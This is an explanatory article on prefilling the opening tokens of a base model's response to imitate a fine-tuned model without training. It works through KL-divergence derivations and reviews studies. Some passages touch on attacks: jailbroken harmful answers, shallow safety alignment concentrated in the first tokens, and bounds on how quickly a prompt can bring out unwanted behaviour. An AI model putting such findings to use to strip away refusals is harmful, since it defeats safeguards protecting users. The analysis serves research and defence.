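# Prefilling the First Tokens of a Response to Align a Language Model Without Training

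## What prefilling is and what it is meant to replace

Prefilling steers a language model by supplying the first few words of its response and letting the model write the rest. The model's weights do not change. As an alignment method, prefilling tries to get the kind of answer that normally requires further training from a model that has only learned to predict text. The opening words may come from a fine-tuned model, a smaller model, a dictionary or an automated search.

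### How a language model produces a response

Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words and otherwise parts of words or punctuation marks. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given any piece of text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities make up the next-token distribution. In Barolo's example, the text "The study found that" might give "participants" 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, either by taking the most probable (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

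This procedure is autoregressive generation. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product of one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the text before it and is computed the same way whether the model generated that text or a person typed it in. A token's position matters, though, because it can influence only the tokens after it. The first token of a response is therefore part of the context for all the rest.

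### Base models and what further training changes

Developers first train a model to predict the next token on a very large collection of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues an instruction as if it were the beginning of a document. For example, when prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 might well produce more phrases like the prompt (Fortune, 2022). That is a reasonable continuation, since such a line on a web page could easily belong to a list of similar lines. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report that base models given a question tend to repeat it, invent further questions, add background to it, or answer it in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

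Base models often fail to translate when asked, but not always. In *Prefix Text as a Yarn*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested them on 500 sentences in four translation directions, choosing at random from ten wordings of the request. The models produced a translation, good or bad, in 31.8% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for English-to-Ukrainian to 39.6% for Chinese-to-Portuguese. They could evidently translate some of the time, but the wording of the request did not reliably get them to do so.

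The usual remedy is more training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that later work built on:

1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on instructions paired with desired answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text is now about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good responses.
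2. Human labelers rank several outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model.

The second and third steps are preference training. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the full procedure to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

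OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this training also used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and suggests that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. If that is right, something smaller than training might also unlock them.

### Prefilling

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, give the clearest definition. Split a response into an opening c and a continuation y. The probability of the two together is then

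$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model begins its response with c, and the second is the probability that it then continues with y. In prefilling, someone other than the model chooses c, and the model generates y from the second factor with its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning can change both factors.

Suppose a base model is given the question "How long should I boil an egg?" and its response begins with the supplied words "How long should". The model continues "I boil potatoes? How long should I boil rice?", as if the text were a list of cooking questions. If the supplied words are instead "For a firm yolk,", it continues "boil a large egg for about ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." Both continuations are good predictions of the text that would follow. The model answers the question in the second case because the opening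 belongs to a document in which somebody answers it.

Wang and colleagues observed this behaviour in Olmo-3-7B, an open base model from the Allen Institute for AI. When its response to a maths problem begins with "Answer", a short answer follows, but when it begins with a paragraph break and "Okay", the model deliberates at length and checks its work. The "Okay" opening raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 42% with no opening to 78%.

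### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea behind prefilling as a substitute for training is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. As evidence, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. On 300 test prompts, human raters found its responses as good as or better than those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that did have preference training, in 65%.

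If fine-tuning mostly selects a format, then a few tokens that commit the response to that format might select it too, and the base model would fill in the rest from its own knowledge. Lin and colleagues strengthened the case by comparing base and fine-tuned models token by token and finding that the models mostly agreed, but disagreed more near the start of a response. They also reported that a base model could answer a question fluently once the response began "Thank you for asking! The".

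The step does not necessarily follow, however. Fine-tuning changes weights that act at every position of every response, whereas an opening affects the rest of a response only through its text. For instance, Zhou and colleagues trained their model to emit a special token at the end of its turn, but an opening does not teach a model when to stop.

Later studies have also found less support for the hypothesis itself than early work did. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, called it "at best, an over-simplification". When they fine-tuned models on growing numbers of examples, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling, and overall accuracy rose roughly as a power law in the number of examples. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in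 Alignment*, found a similar split. They isolated the part of alignment that can be captured by changing only the model's output layer. This part was enough for their tests of safety and toxicity, but it fell short on maths problems and on questions that test truthfulness.

The dispute was partly over what "knowledge" and "superficial" mean. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced both words with a quantity, namely the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many otherwise complex tasks. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2% on grade-school maths problems, where the pretrained models in the study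 scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. But for the smaller SmolLM3, accuracy on the same problems kept improving until programs reached around six gigabytes. The critics and defenders were therefore partly measuring different things, because a little information improves performance a great deal, but the final gains can require very large programs.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what simple classifiers could read from a model's internal states with what the model answered, in six base models and their post-trained versions. The classifiers could tell whether negated statements were true with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, yet several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected this, but on average it made answers worse on a second task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock finds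 the results largely consistent with the hypothesis as far as the representation of the text goes, but the change from post-training was not confined to the final stages of processing. A base model may well have what it needs for a correct answer, but the correction Laubrock observed came from changed weights, and the study did not test whether a prefilled opening could have the same effect.

### Three meanings of "aligned"

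Papers in this area use "aligned" for at least three different things, and a method can succeed at one while failing another.

"Alignment" often just means that the model follows instructions, such as translating a sentence when told to. Zhan and colleagues use the word this way when they describe alignment as fitting outputs to "specific downstream requirements". Accuracy and translation scores measure this kind of alignment reasonably well. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" instead, to prevent confusion with AI safety.

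Elsewhere, an aligned model is one whose responses are rated highly by a person or another language model. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in general. Lin and colleagues scored responses on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety, combining several questions in one evaluation.

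Then there is the refusal of harmful requests. *Aligner* (2023) files this under "value alignment" and keeps it apart from instruction-following.

A judge can prefer the responses of a model that is worse at the task. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 chat-style LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths examples. The chat-style model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths model 46.5%, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the chat-style model's response 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24% of the time. A model that does well on preference or on the task may also fail to refuse harmful requests. The LIMA model met the requirements of 44 out of 50 ordinary prompts that Zhou and colleagues checked by hand, but it responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. An opening that pushes a base model to comply with instructions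 may also push it to comply with harmful ones.

AI safety researchers also use "alignment" in a stronger sense, to mean that a system has the goals its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Good results in any of the three senses above do not show that a system is aligned in this stronger sense.

### What "training-free" covers

Zhan and colleagues call their method, PreTTY, which supplies one or two tokens, "training-free". This is accurate for the large base model, because the method doesn't update its weights, but two of the three token sources in their experiments depended on training. One was a version of the same base model after supervised fine-tuning, and another was a smaller model already trained for the task, such as a 600-million-parameter translation system. The third was a bilingual dictionary, which required no model trained for the task but worked least well of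 the three in translation.

The program-length measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues counts any additional model a program needs. By this measure, using one fixed two-token opening for all prompts adds fewer than 40 bits, plus a little code, while using a 600-million-parameter model to write the openings adds over a gigabyte at 16 bits per parameter. If the opening comes from the fine-tuned model that prefilling was supposed to replace, the user has saved no training. Such prefilling can still help show what fine-tuning changed, and Zhan and colleagues argue that it can avoid damage that fine-tuning does to a model's earlier knowledge.

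Searching for a fixed opening, as Wang and colleagues do, needs no second model, but it does need many trial responses from the base model. Less obviously, it also depends on earlier training. "Okay" works on Olmo-3-7B at least partly because so many of the worked solutions in that model's training data begin with it.

### The choices a user faces

Someone who wants to try prefilling has four decisions to make, and their order matters because a bad first decision makes the other three pointless.

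1. Does the method suit the two models? One is the base model. The other is the target model, meaning the fine-tuned model whose behaviour the user wants to reproduce. The base model must already be able to do the task once it has started properly. This can fail: Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B among those they tried.
2. Where does the opening come from? The source model may be the target model itself or a smaller one, and a dictionary or a search can stand in for it. The words do have to relate to the answer. Random words in the right language did not help Zhan and colleagues' base model to translate.
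3. How long is the opening? The hand-over point is the position where the source stops and the base model takes over. An opening that consists of a lone punctuation mark or a number may give too little guidance. A longer one costs more to produce and carries over more of the source's mistakes.
4. How will the user test the result? The test has to match the sense of "aligned" that the user cares about, and the fair comparisons are with the target model and with the same base model under a well-written prompt.

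## When a borrowed opening reproduces a fine-tuned model

Prefilling is easiest to analyse when the target model itself writes the first k tokens of a response and the base model writes the rest. The goal is a response the target might have written alone. How close the result comes depends on how much the two models disagree after the first k tokens, and there is an exact formula for it.

### The chain-rule result

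Call the target model F, the base model B and the prompt x. F(y | x) is the probability that the target writes the whole response y, including the token that ends it. The hybrid distribution, q, is the distribution of responses whose first k tokens come from F and whose remainder comes from B. If hₜ is the part of the response before position t, then

$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_{t \le k} F(y_t \mid x, h_t)\; \prod_{t > k} B(y_t \mid x, h_t)$$

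The usual measure of how far q is from F is the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(F \,\|\, q) = \sum_y F(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{F(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions assign the same probability to every response, and it grows when F generates responses that are unlikely under q. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. If q gave each of F's responses half the probability that F gives it, and assigned the remaining half to responses that F never generates, the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

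F(y | x) is also a product of one factor per token, and its first k factors are the same as those of q. They cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

$$\ln \frac{F(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t > k} \ln \frac{F(y_t \mid x, h_t)}{B(y_t \mid x, h_t)}$$

The KL divergence is the average of this sum over responses that F writes. Take one position t and hold the preceding text hₜ fixed. Averaging the logarithm over the next token that F might write gives the per-token KL divergence between F and B at that position. Averaging again, over all the beginnings hₜ that F might have written, gives the result:

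$$\mathrm{KL}(F \,\|\, q) = \sum_{t > k} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim F}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(F(\cdot \mid x, h_t) \,\|\, B(\cdot \mid x, h_t)\big)\Big]$$

Because this is an equality, the hybrid is close to the target exactly when the sum over the later positions is small. The borrowed positions contribute nothing, however much the models disagree there. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove the underlying chain rule for language models that write fixed-length texts. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the same sum for responses of varying length, where positions after the end of a response add nothing.

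The averages are over text that F generates, but not all published measurements use such text. Wang and colleagues compared their models on responses generated by the trained model, as this formula requires, and found that the divergence peaks within the first two positions. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, also found a peak in the first few tokens, but they measured it on harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo. The target models would rarely generate those answers, so the divergences measured on them are not the terms of this sum.

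The formula leads to a practical estimate of the KL divergence, which is infeasible to compute exactly because it sums over every possible response. The user samples responses from F, runs both models over each one, computes the exact per-token KL at each position after k and adds up the values. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proves that an estimate of this kind is right on average and never has a higher variance than the common alternative. That alternative averages the log ratio of the sampled responses' probabilities and can come out negative, although the true divergence is never negative.

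Many sampling settings discard unlikely tokens. If the base model's settings discard a token that F sometimes writes, the divergence becomes infinite, so it makes most sense to compare the full distributions of both models.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, F and B differ by 2.0 nats at position 1, 1.0 nat at position 2 and 0.01 nats at each later position. One response has 50 later positions and another has 500.

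| Tokens borrowed from F | Remaining KL, 50 later positions | Remaining KL, 500 later positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 nats | 8.0 nats |
| 1 | 1.5 nats | 6.0 nats |
| 2 | 0.5 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 12 | 0.4 nats | 4.9 nats |

Borrowing two tokens removes 3 nats of the difference in both responses. That is six-sevenths of the difference in the short response, but 5 nats remain in the long one, because differences too small to notice at any one position add up over hundreds of positions. Long responses can therefore drift away from the target even when the two models agree almost perfectly at every position after the second. A slightly longer opening does little to prevent this, since borrowing ten more tokens removes only another 0.1 nats in either case.

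### What the remaining divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality translates nats into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(F, q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(F \,\|\, q)}$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. An event can be any property that a response either has or lacks, such as being a correct translation or containing an insult.

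With 0.5 nats remaining, the gap is at most 50 percentage points. If the target translates a sentence correctly 90% of the time, the hybrid must do so at least 40% of the time, which is a weak guarantee even though this case looked good. Guaranteeing a gap of at most ten percentage points would require a total remainder of 0.02 nats or less, which averages 0.0004 nats per position over 50 positions.

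With 5 nats remaining, the right-hand side is 1.58. Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the inequality gives no information from 2 nats upwards. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality replaces the right-hand side with √(1 − e^(−KL)), which is always below 1. At 5 nats this bound is 0.997, so it is no more useful in practice than the first. *On f-Divergences* (2018) sets out both inequalities.

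An empty guarantee doesn't mean that the hybrid is bad. Both inequalities only limit how large the gap could be, and much of a large divergence may lie in things that no reader cares about. For example, F may have learned to end its turn with a special token that B has hardly ever seen. If B gives that token a probability of one in a million, this single position adds 13.8 nats, although the visible text could be identical up to that point. (What B writes instead of stopping is another matter.)

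The divergence can also be small when the hybrid fails in a way users would notice. Suppose the hybrid behaves exactly like F in 95% of responses and in the other 5% falls into a loop that F never produces. KL(F‖q) is then only 0.05 nats, because it averages only over F's responses. A remaining divergence of 0.5 nats is compatible with a hybrid that puts up to 39% of its probability on responses F would never write. It is therefore worth also reading some of the hybrid's responses when relying on the KL figure.

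The guarantee is stronger for short stretches of text than for whole responses. Cao and Vempala consider tests that see only the next w tokens after a beginning taken from the first distribution's text. For documents of n tokens, they prove that such a test's advantage in telling two distributions apart, averaged over all positions, is at most √(w · KL / 2n). In the long example, n is 502 and the remainder is 5 nats, so a test that sees ten tokens at a time has an average advantage of at most 0.22. A reader might still notice that the response as a whole has wandered, even if no single sentence seems odd. The bound does not cover this because each window starts from the target's own text.

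### Openings from a smaller model

If the opening comes from a smaller source model m, the first k factors no longer cancel. Write r for the new hybrid, which takes its first k tokens from m and the rest from B. The same steps give

$$\mathrm{KL}(F \,\|\, r) = \mathrm{KL}(F_{1:k} \,\|\, m_{1:k}) + \sum_{t > k} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim F}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(F(\cdot \mid x, h_t) \,\|\, B(\cdot \mid x, h_t)\big)\Big]$$

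where F₁:ₖ and m₁:ₖ are the two models' distributions over openings of k tokens. The second term is the old remainder, unchanged. The first is the price of using a substitute for F. In the short invented example, suppose that m's distribution over two-token openings is 0.8 nats from F's. The total is then 1.3 nats, compared with 0.5 if F writes the opening and 3.5 if B writes everything. The small model is worth using as long as its first term stays below the 3.0 nats that B alone would lose on those two tokens.

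The first term is a sum over positions, so each extra token that m writes replaces B's divergence from F at that position with m's. From position 3 onwards, B is only 0.01 nats from F, and a small model will rarely be closer. So m should usually hand over to B early.

The first term, however, measures distance from the target F, which is not always the best model for the task. In the translation tests of Zhan and colleagues, openings from a small model built only for translation did slightly better than openings from the general-purpose target. Divergence from F is therefore a good measure of how closely a model imitates F, but translation quality has to be measured directly.

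### Sampled and fixed openings

So far, the source has drawn a new opening for each response, so over many responses each opening appears as often as F or m would write it. Other methods use the same opening s every time. Even with a perfect base model, these methods can at best reproduce F conditioned on s, meaning the responses F would write when it begins with s, and not F's own distribution.

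The distance between F conditioned on s and F is easy to work out. Conditioning removes all responses that begin differently and divides the probability of the others by F(s | x), the probability that F opens with s. Every remaining response therefore has the same ratio, 1/F(s | x), and its logarithm is the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(F(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, F\big) = -\ln F(s \mid x)$$

The KL divergence is 0.04 nats if F opens with s 96% of the time, and 2.3 nats if it does so 10% of the time. The total variation distance is exactly 1 − F(s | x), which is 0.04 in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

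When B writes the continuation, the disagreement between the two models after s comes on top:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_s \,\|\, F) = -\ln F(s \mid x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(B(\cdot \mid x, s) \,\|\, F(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

where q_s is the distribution of responses that begin with s and continue from B. The order of the two distributions has changed, and the averages now run over text that B writes. This is unavoidable, because F sometimes opens in ways that q_s never does, and KL(F‖q_s) is then infinite.

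Some real models come close to the 96% case. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to Gemma-7b-1.1-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, and 96.7% of its responses began with "I am unable". Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The Llama figure combines two phrases, though, and a user can fix only one of them. If the two were equally common, the negative log of either one's frequency would be about 0.73 nats instead of 0.04. Both percentages are also frequencies across many prompts. The average of −ln F(s | x) over prompts is at least as large as the figure computed from the average frequency, and it can be much larger if the model hardly ever uses the phrase on some prompts. On ordinary requests, the target model would assign almost no probability to a fixed refusal.

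For reasoning models, the divergence is moderate. Wang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised the probability of their chosen opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, so always supplying it produces a divergence of about 0.43 nats from the trained model. This divergence doesn't necessarily reduce quality. If the target F solves more problems when it begins with s than when it begins in other ways, F conditioned on s solves more problems than F.

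### The approximation behind PreTTY

Zhan and colleagues state the aim of PreTTY as an approximate equation, their Equation 4. In the notation used here it is

$$B(y \mid x, s) \approx F(y \mid x)$$

Only the left side is conditioned on an opening. The paper presents the relation as an ideal, but taken literally for a single opening s, it holds only if F nearly always begins with s. Suppose F begins the translation of some sentence with "Yesterday" half the time and "He" the other half. A base model given "Yesterday" will write only translations that begin that way. However good those translations are, their distribution is at least 0.69 nats away from F's full distribution.

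Two other statements can be true. The first is that B and F continue in about the same way after the same opening s. The second, the chain-rule result, is that if the source draws a new s from F for each response, the responses match F's over many draws. Zhan and colleagues write that an opening from the fine-tuned model "directly approximates" their equation by sampling from that model's output. That is right if the model samples its openings and the user cares about the average over many responses.

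The experiments used the first tokens of the target's output, but the paper does not give the decoding settings. If the target decoded greedily, each sentence had a single fixed opening, and the penalty of −ln F(s | x) applies. This probably did little harm, because the experiments scored the quality of one translation per sentence, and that quality does not depend on whether the model might have started differently. A fixed opening would matter more to someone who samples many answers and takes a vote, or who wants responses as varied as the target's.

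### Similar distributions and identical greedy output

A user who always decodes greedily may want only the single response that F would produce that way. Fixing the opening then has no downside, as long as it is the one F would pick. After the opening, the two models need to have the same most probable token at each step, which is different from having close distributions.

Some invented numbers show how poorly per-token KL can predict whether two models pick the same word under greedy decoding. At one position, F gives "the" 51% and "a" 49%, while B gives them 49% and 51%. The per-token KL is less than 0.001 nats, but the models pick different words. At another position, F gives a token 99% and B gives it 40%, and both models divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. The per-token KL is 0.86 nats, but both models pick the same word. Over fifty such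 positions in a row, the KL would total 43 nats and the greedy text would still be identical.

Zhan and colleagues computed KL divergence over the whole vocabulary and checked how often the target's top choice was among the base model's K most probable tokens, for K up to 20. When K is large, the second measure can count very different predictions as agreement. The base model's twentieth most probable token has a probability of at most 5%, so if the target is certain of that token, the per-token KL is at least about 3 nats, and greedy decoding from the base model would pick a different one.

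Exact matches under greedy decoding also become less likely as the output gets longer, because after one different token the two models are continuing different texts. If their top tokens had an independent 99% chance of matching at each position, the chance of an identical continuation would be about 61% over 50 tokens and under 1% over 500. Many of the different continuations would be just as good, which is one reason to judge a prefilled model by the quality of its answers as well as by its resemblance to the target.

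### Why a few tokens can be enough

We can use the chain rule to check whether two tokens are enough, but not to explain why they would be. A common explanation treats the base model as a mixture of the kinds of document it was trained on, such as translations, lists of questions, forum posts and worked solutions. After an instruction, the model's prediction is a weighted average of how each kind of document would continue, and each new token shifts the weights towards the kinds in which that token is likely. This is Bayes' rule, with the weights before the opening as the prior and the weights after it as the posterior.

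Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the wanted kind of text starts with a weight of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The opening has two tokens, and each is 20 times more likely under the wanted kind than under the rest. The first token raises the odds to 20 to 19, or 51%. The second raises them to 400 to 19, or about 95%. A third such token would raise the weight only to 99.8%, so the first two produce most of the increase.

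The account may also explain why random words in the right language did not help the base model translate. A random Chinese verb is no more likely at the start of a good translation than in many other kinds of Chinese text, so it barely changes how likely a good translation is relative to those other kinds.

If the account is right, it also limits the remainder. Call the wanted kind of text G and its weight after the opening π. B gives every continuation at least π times the probability that G gives it, so the divergence of B from G over the whole continuation is at most −ln π, however long the continuation is. At 95% this is about 0.05 nats. For a target that resembles G without being identical to it,

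$$\mathrm{KL}\big(F(\cdot \mid x,s) \,\|\, B(\cdot \mid x,s)\big) \le \mathrm{KL}\big(F(\cdot \mid x,s) \,\|\, G(\cdot \mid x,s)\big) - \ln \pi$$

The last term is the base model's remaining uncertainty about what kind of text it is continuing, and a good opening can reduce it to almost zero. The other term is whatever fine-tuning added that was not in any kind of pretraining text. An opening does little to reduce this term, which can grow with the length of the response.

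Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalized the mixture view in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. In their setting, each training document has a hidden concept. The concept governs a hidden Markov model, which generates the document by moving between unobserved states and emitting a token from each. They assume that the language model has learned the distribution of these documents exactly, that the prompt's concept is one of those in the training data, and that the examples distinguish it clearly enough from the others. They also assume several technical conditions on the tokens that separate the examples. Under these assumptions, they prove that the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples goes to infinity. The result covers only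 the top answer in that limit, so it does not directly apply to a two-token opening.

Their experiments are relevant to the second assumption. Small models learned from examples in the prompt after being trained on synthetic documents from five concepts. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept, or when the prompt came from a concept outside the training data. A prompt could select among the kinds of text the models had seen, but it could not create a new kind.

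Later work relaxed the assumption of infinitely many examples. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assume that pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks and prove that a limited number of examples is enough, because the model mainly has to identify the task, not learn it. According to a survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), another analysis bounds the error for a mixture of N components by log N divided by the context length. This bound is weakest when the context is very short, as it is in prefilling.

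The result closest to prefilling comes from research on attacks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, introduced behaviour expectation bounds. They split a language model into a badly behaved component with prior weight α and a well-behaved one, and asked how long a prompt must be to bring out the bad component. They assume that the components stay distinguishable: on text from the bad component, the expected KL divergence between the two over the next sentence is always above some number β, however much text has come before. They also assume that the bad component scores below a fixed negative threshold after any prompt. After n sentences from the bad component, the divergence of the whole model from that component is then less than

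$$\ln\big(1 + e^{\,\ln(1/\alpha) - \beta n}\big)$$

This falls steadily until n reaches ln(1/α)/β and then drops quickly to zero. The derivation doesn't assume that the component is bad, so the expression applies equally to text that a user wants. With n counted in tokens instead of sentences, α = 5% and β = ln 20, the expression gives 0.049 nats after two tokens, close to the exact value of 0.046 in the invented example.

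Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-13B-Chat and found that ln(1/α)/β was about three sentences. Across their tests ln(1/α) was between 18 and 30, so a behaviour with a prior weight below one in sixty million could surface after a few sentences. Their estimate of β was one fifth as large in a pretrained model without alignment training, so each sentence gave less evidence about the kind of text. No one can extract the true components of a language model, so Wolf and colleagues used copies fine-tuned to show the behaviour instead. This makes the numbers rough, and the experiments illustrate the mixture assumption more than they test it.

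Any distribution can be split into components in countless ways, so assuming a mixture explains something only if one component is close to the target and a few tokens separate it from the rest. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) shows, without assumptions about the form of the distribution, how generation can settle on one sub-population of responses within a narrow window. It also reports that in language models these windows often coincided with mistakes on maths and reasoning problems. If such a window falls in the middle of a solution, an opening may come too early to control which sub-population the model settles on.

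Per-token measurements can test the mixture account. If the target were one of the kinds of text in the base model, with a prior weight of 5%, the total divergence between the two models could never exceed 3.0 nats, so the per-token KL would fade as the response went on. In the long invented example the total was 8 nats, so the target's weight could be at most 0.03%. If the 0.01 nats per position continued forever, the weight would have to be zero. A divergence that persists late into long responses is therefore a sign that training produced something outside the mixture. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, reports this pattern on safety prompts, where the per-token KL from the starting model stays high across positions, while on general prompts it stays very low. If the target were a model like that, two borrowed tokens would probably leave most of the difference on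 safety prompts.

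## Measuring where the two models differ

A short opening is enough only if the target model and the base model differ mainly at the start of a response. Anyone who can run both models can check this before building anything, without any training and without generating text from the base model.

### Running the check

1. Collect a few hundred prompts of the kind the system will actually receive. Keep different kinds of request apart, because two models can agree on ordinary questions and disagree on dangerous ones.
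2. Let the target model answer each prompt, sampling from its full distribution. Store the exact tokens, including the one that ends the response.
3. Feed each stored response to both models. A language model can compute its next-token distribution for every position of an existing text in a single pass, so this step is quick.
4. At each position, find the token that the target considers most probable, and record that token's rank and probability in the base model's distribution. Also compute the per-token KL divergence from the target to the base model over the whole vocabulary.
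5. Plot the ranks and the KL against position.

The two models must split text into the same tokens, or the positions won't line up. Each model should receive the prompt in the format it will get in use, such as a chat template for the target and a plain question-and-answer layout for the base model. A badly formatted prompt makes the base model look more different from the target than it would with a good one.

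The average rank can be misleading because ranks run into the tens of thousands, so one token at rank 10,000 adds 10 to the average of a thousand responses. The share of positions where the base model ranks the target's preferred token first is less sensitive to such outliers.

Responses also end at different points. Suppose the two models differ by 0.01 nats per position on half of the responses, which stop after 50 tokens, and by 0.3 on the other half, which continue. If the average covers only responses that have not ended, it jumps from 0.155 to 0.3 after position 50, even though the per-position difference has not changed within any response. The chain-rule sum counts finished responses as zero, which gives 0.15 after position 50.

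Averaging can also hide peaks. If every 200-token response has five disagreements of 1 nat at random positions, and the models agree completely at the other 195, the average curve is flat at 0.025 nats and looks like a small difference everywhere. It therefore helps to look at single responses too, and to note how much of each one's later KL comes from its ten largest values.

### Ranks: which tokens fine-tuning changes

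The rank method comes from Lin and colleagues. They let a fine-tuned model answer 1,000 prompts by greedy decoding, so that every token in the response was the model's top choice. They then looked up each token's rank in the base model and sorted the positions into three groups:

- unshifted, if the base model also ranked the token first;
- marginal, if it ranked the token second or third;
- shifted, if it ranked the token fourth or lower.

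For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Lin and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with Vicuna-7B, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-Instruct. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning, while Llama-2-Chat also had preference training. In all three pairs, roughly 5–8% of positions were shifted.

Most of the shifted tokens concerned style or safety. "Thank", "Hello" and "Great" are polite openings, "Here" and "1" introduce lists, and "However", "cannot" and "sorry" appear in warnings and refusals. Tokens that carried facts were mostly unshifted. In an example where the answer was "Chihuahua", the base model's top choices included the breed's name and most of the details about its weight and length.

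The differences also shrank as the response went on. The average KL fell, and the base model's probability for the target's token rose, sometimes to nearly 1. The average rank dropped below 5 soon after the fifth token.

These results are encouraging for prefilling, but at a rate of 7.8%, a 300-token response has about 23 shifted positions, and a two-token opening can cover at most two of them. Some of the shifted tokens will also come late in the response. For example, "Remember" typically introduces a closing reminder, which a base model might never write on its own.

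Counting tokens also treats all of them as equally important. "Cannot" is a single token, but it can decide whether the response is a refusal. A small share of shifted tokens can therefore change the model's behavior a lot.

When the ranks were measured, the base model was given the target's own text up to each position. In actual prefilling, it continues from its own text after the hand-over point. The ranks therefore show how well the base model can follow the target's text, but not how long its own continuation will stay close to what the target would write.

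Rank and KL can disagree, so both are worth recording. A marginal token's probability in the base model may be anywhere from almost zero to nearly one half, and its rank doesn't show which. Zhan and colleagues' top-K agreement figures for PreTTY have the same limitation.

### KL on harmful answers

Qi and colleagues plotted the per-token KL between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and between Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Their prompts were the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, which cover 11 kinds of harmful use. In both pairs, the KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They concluded that safety training had changed little beyond those tokens, and called this shallow safety alignment.

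Because the scored answers came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo and not from the target models, this curve is not the quantity that the chain-rule result needs. Beyond the first position, it shows how a safety-trained model would continue an answer that it would hardly ever have begun. (The value at the first position is valid, because only the prompt comes before it.)

The choice of text matters because the chain-rule sum weights each beginning by how often the target writes it. If the target complies with 1% of harmful requests, a total difference of 5 nats within its compliant answers would add only 0.05 nats to the sum. Perfect agreement within those answers would not show whether the base model can continue a refusal the way the target does.

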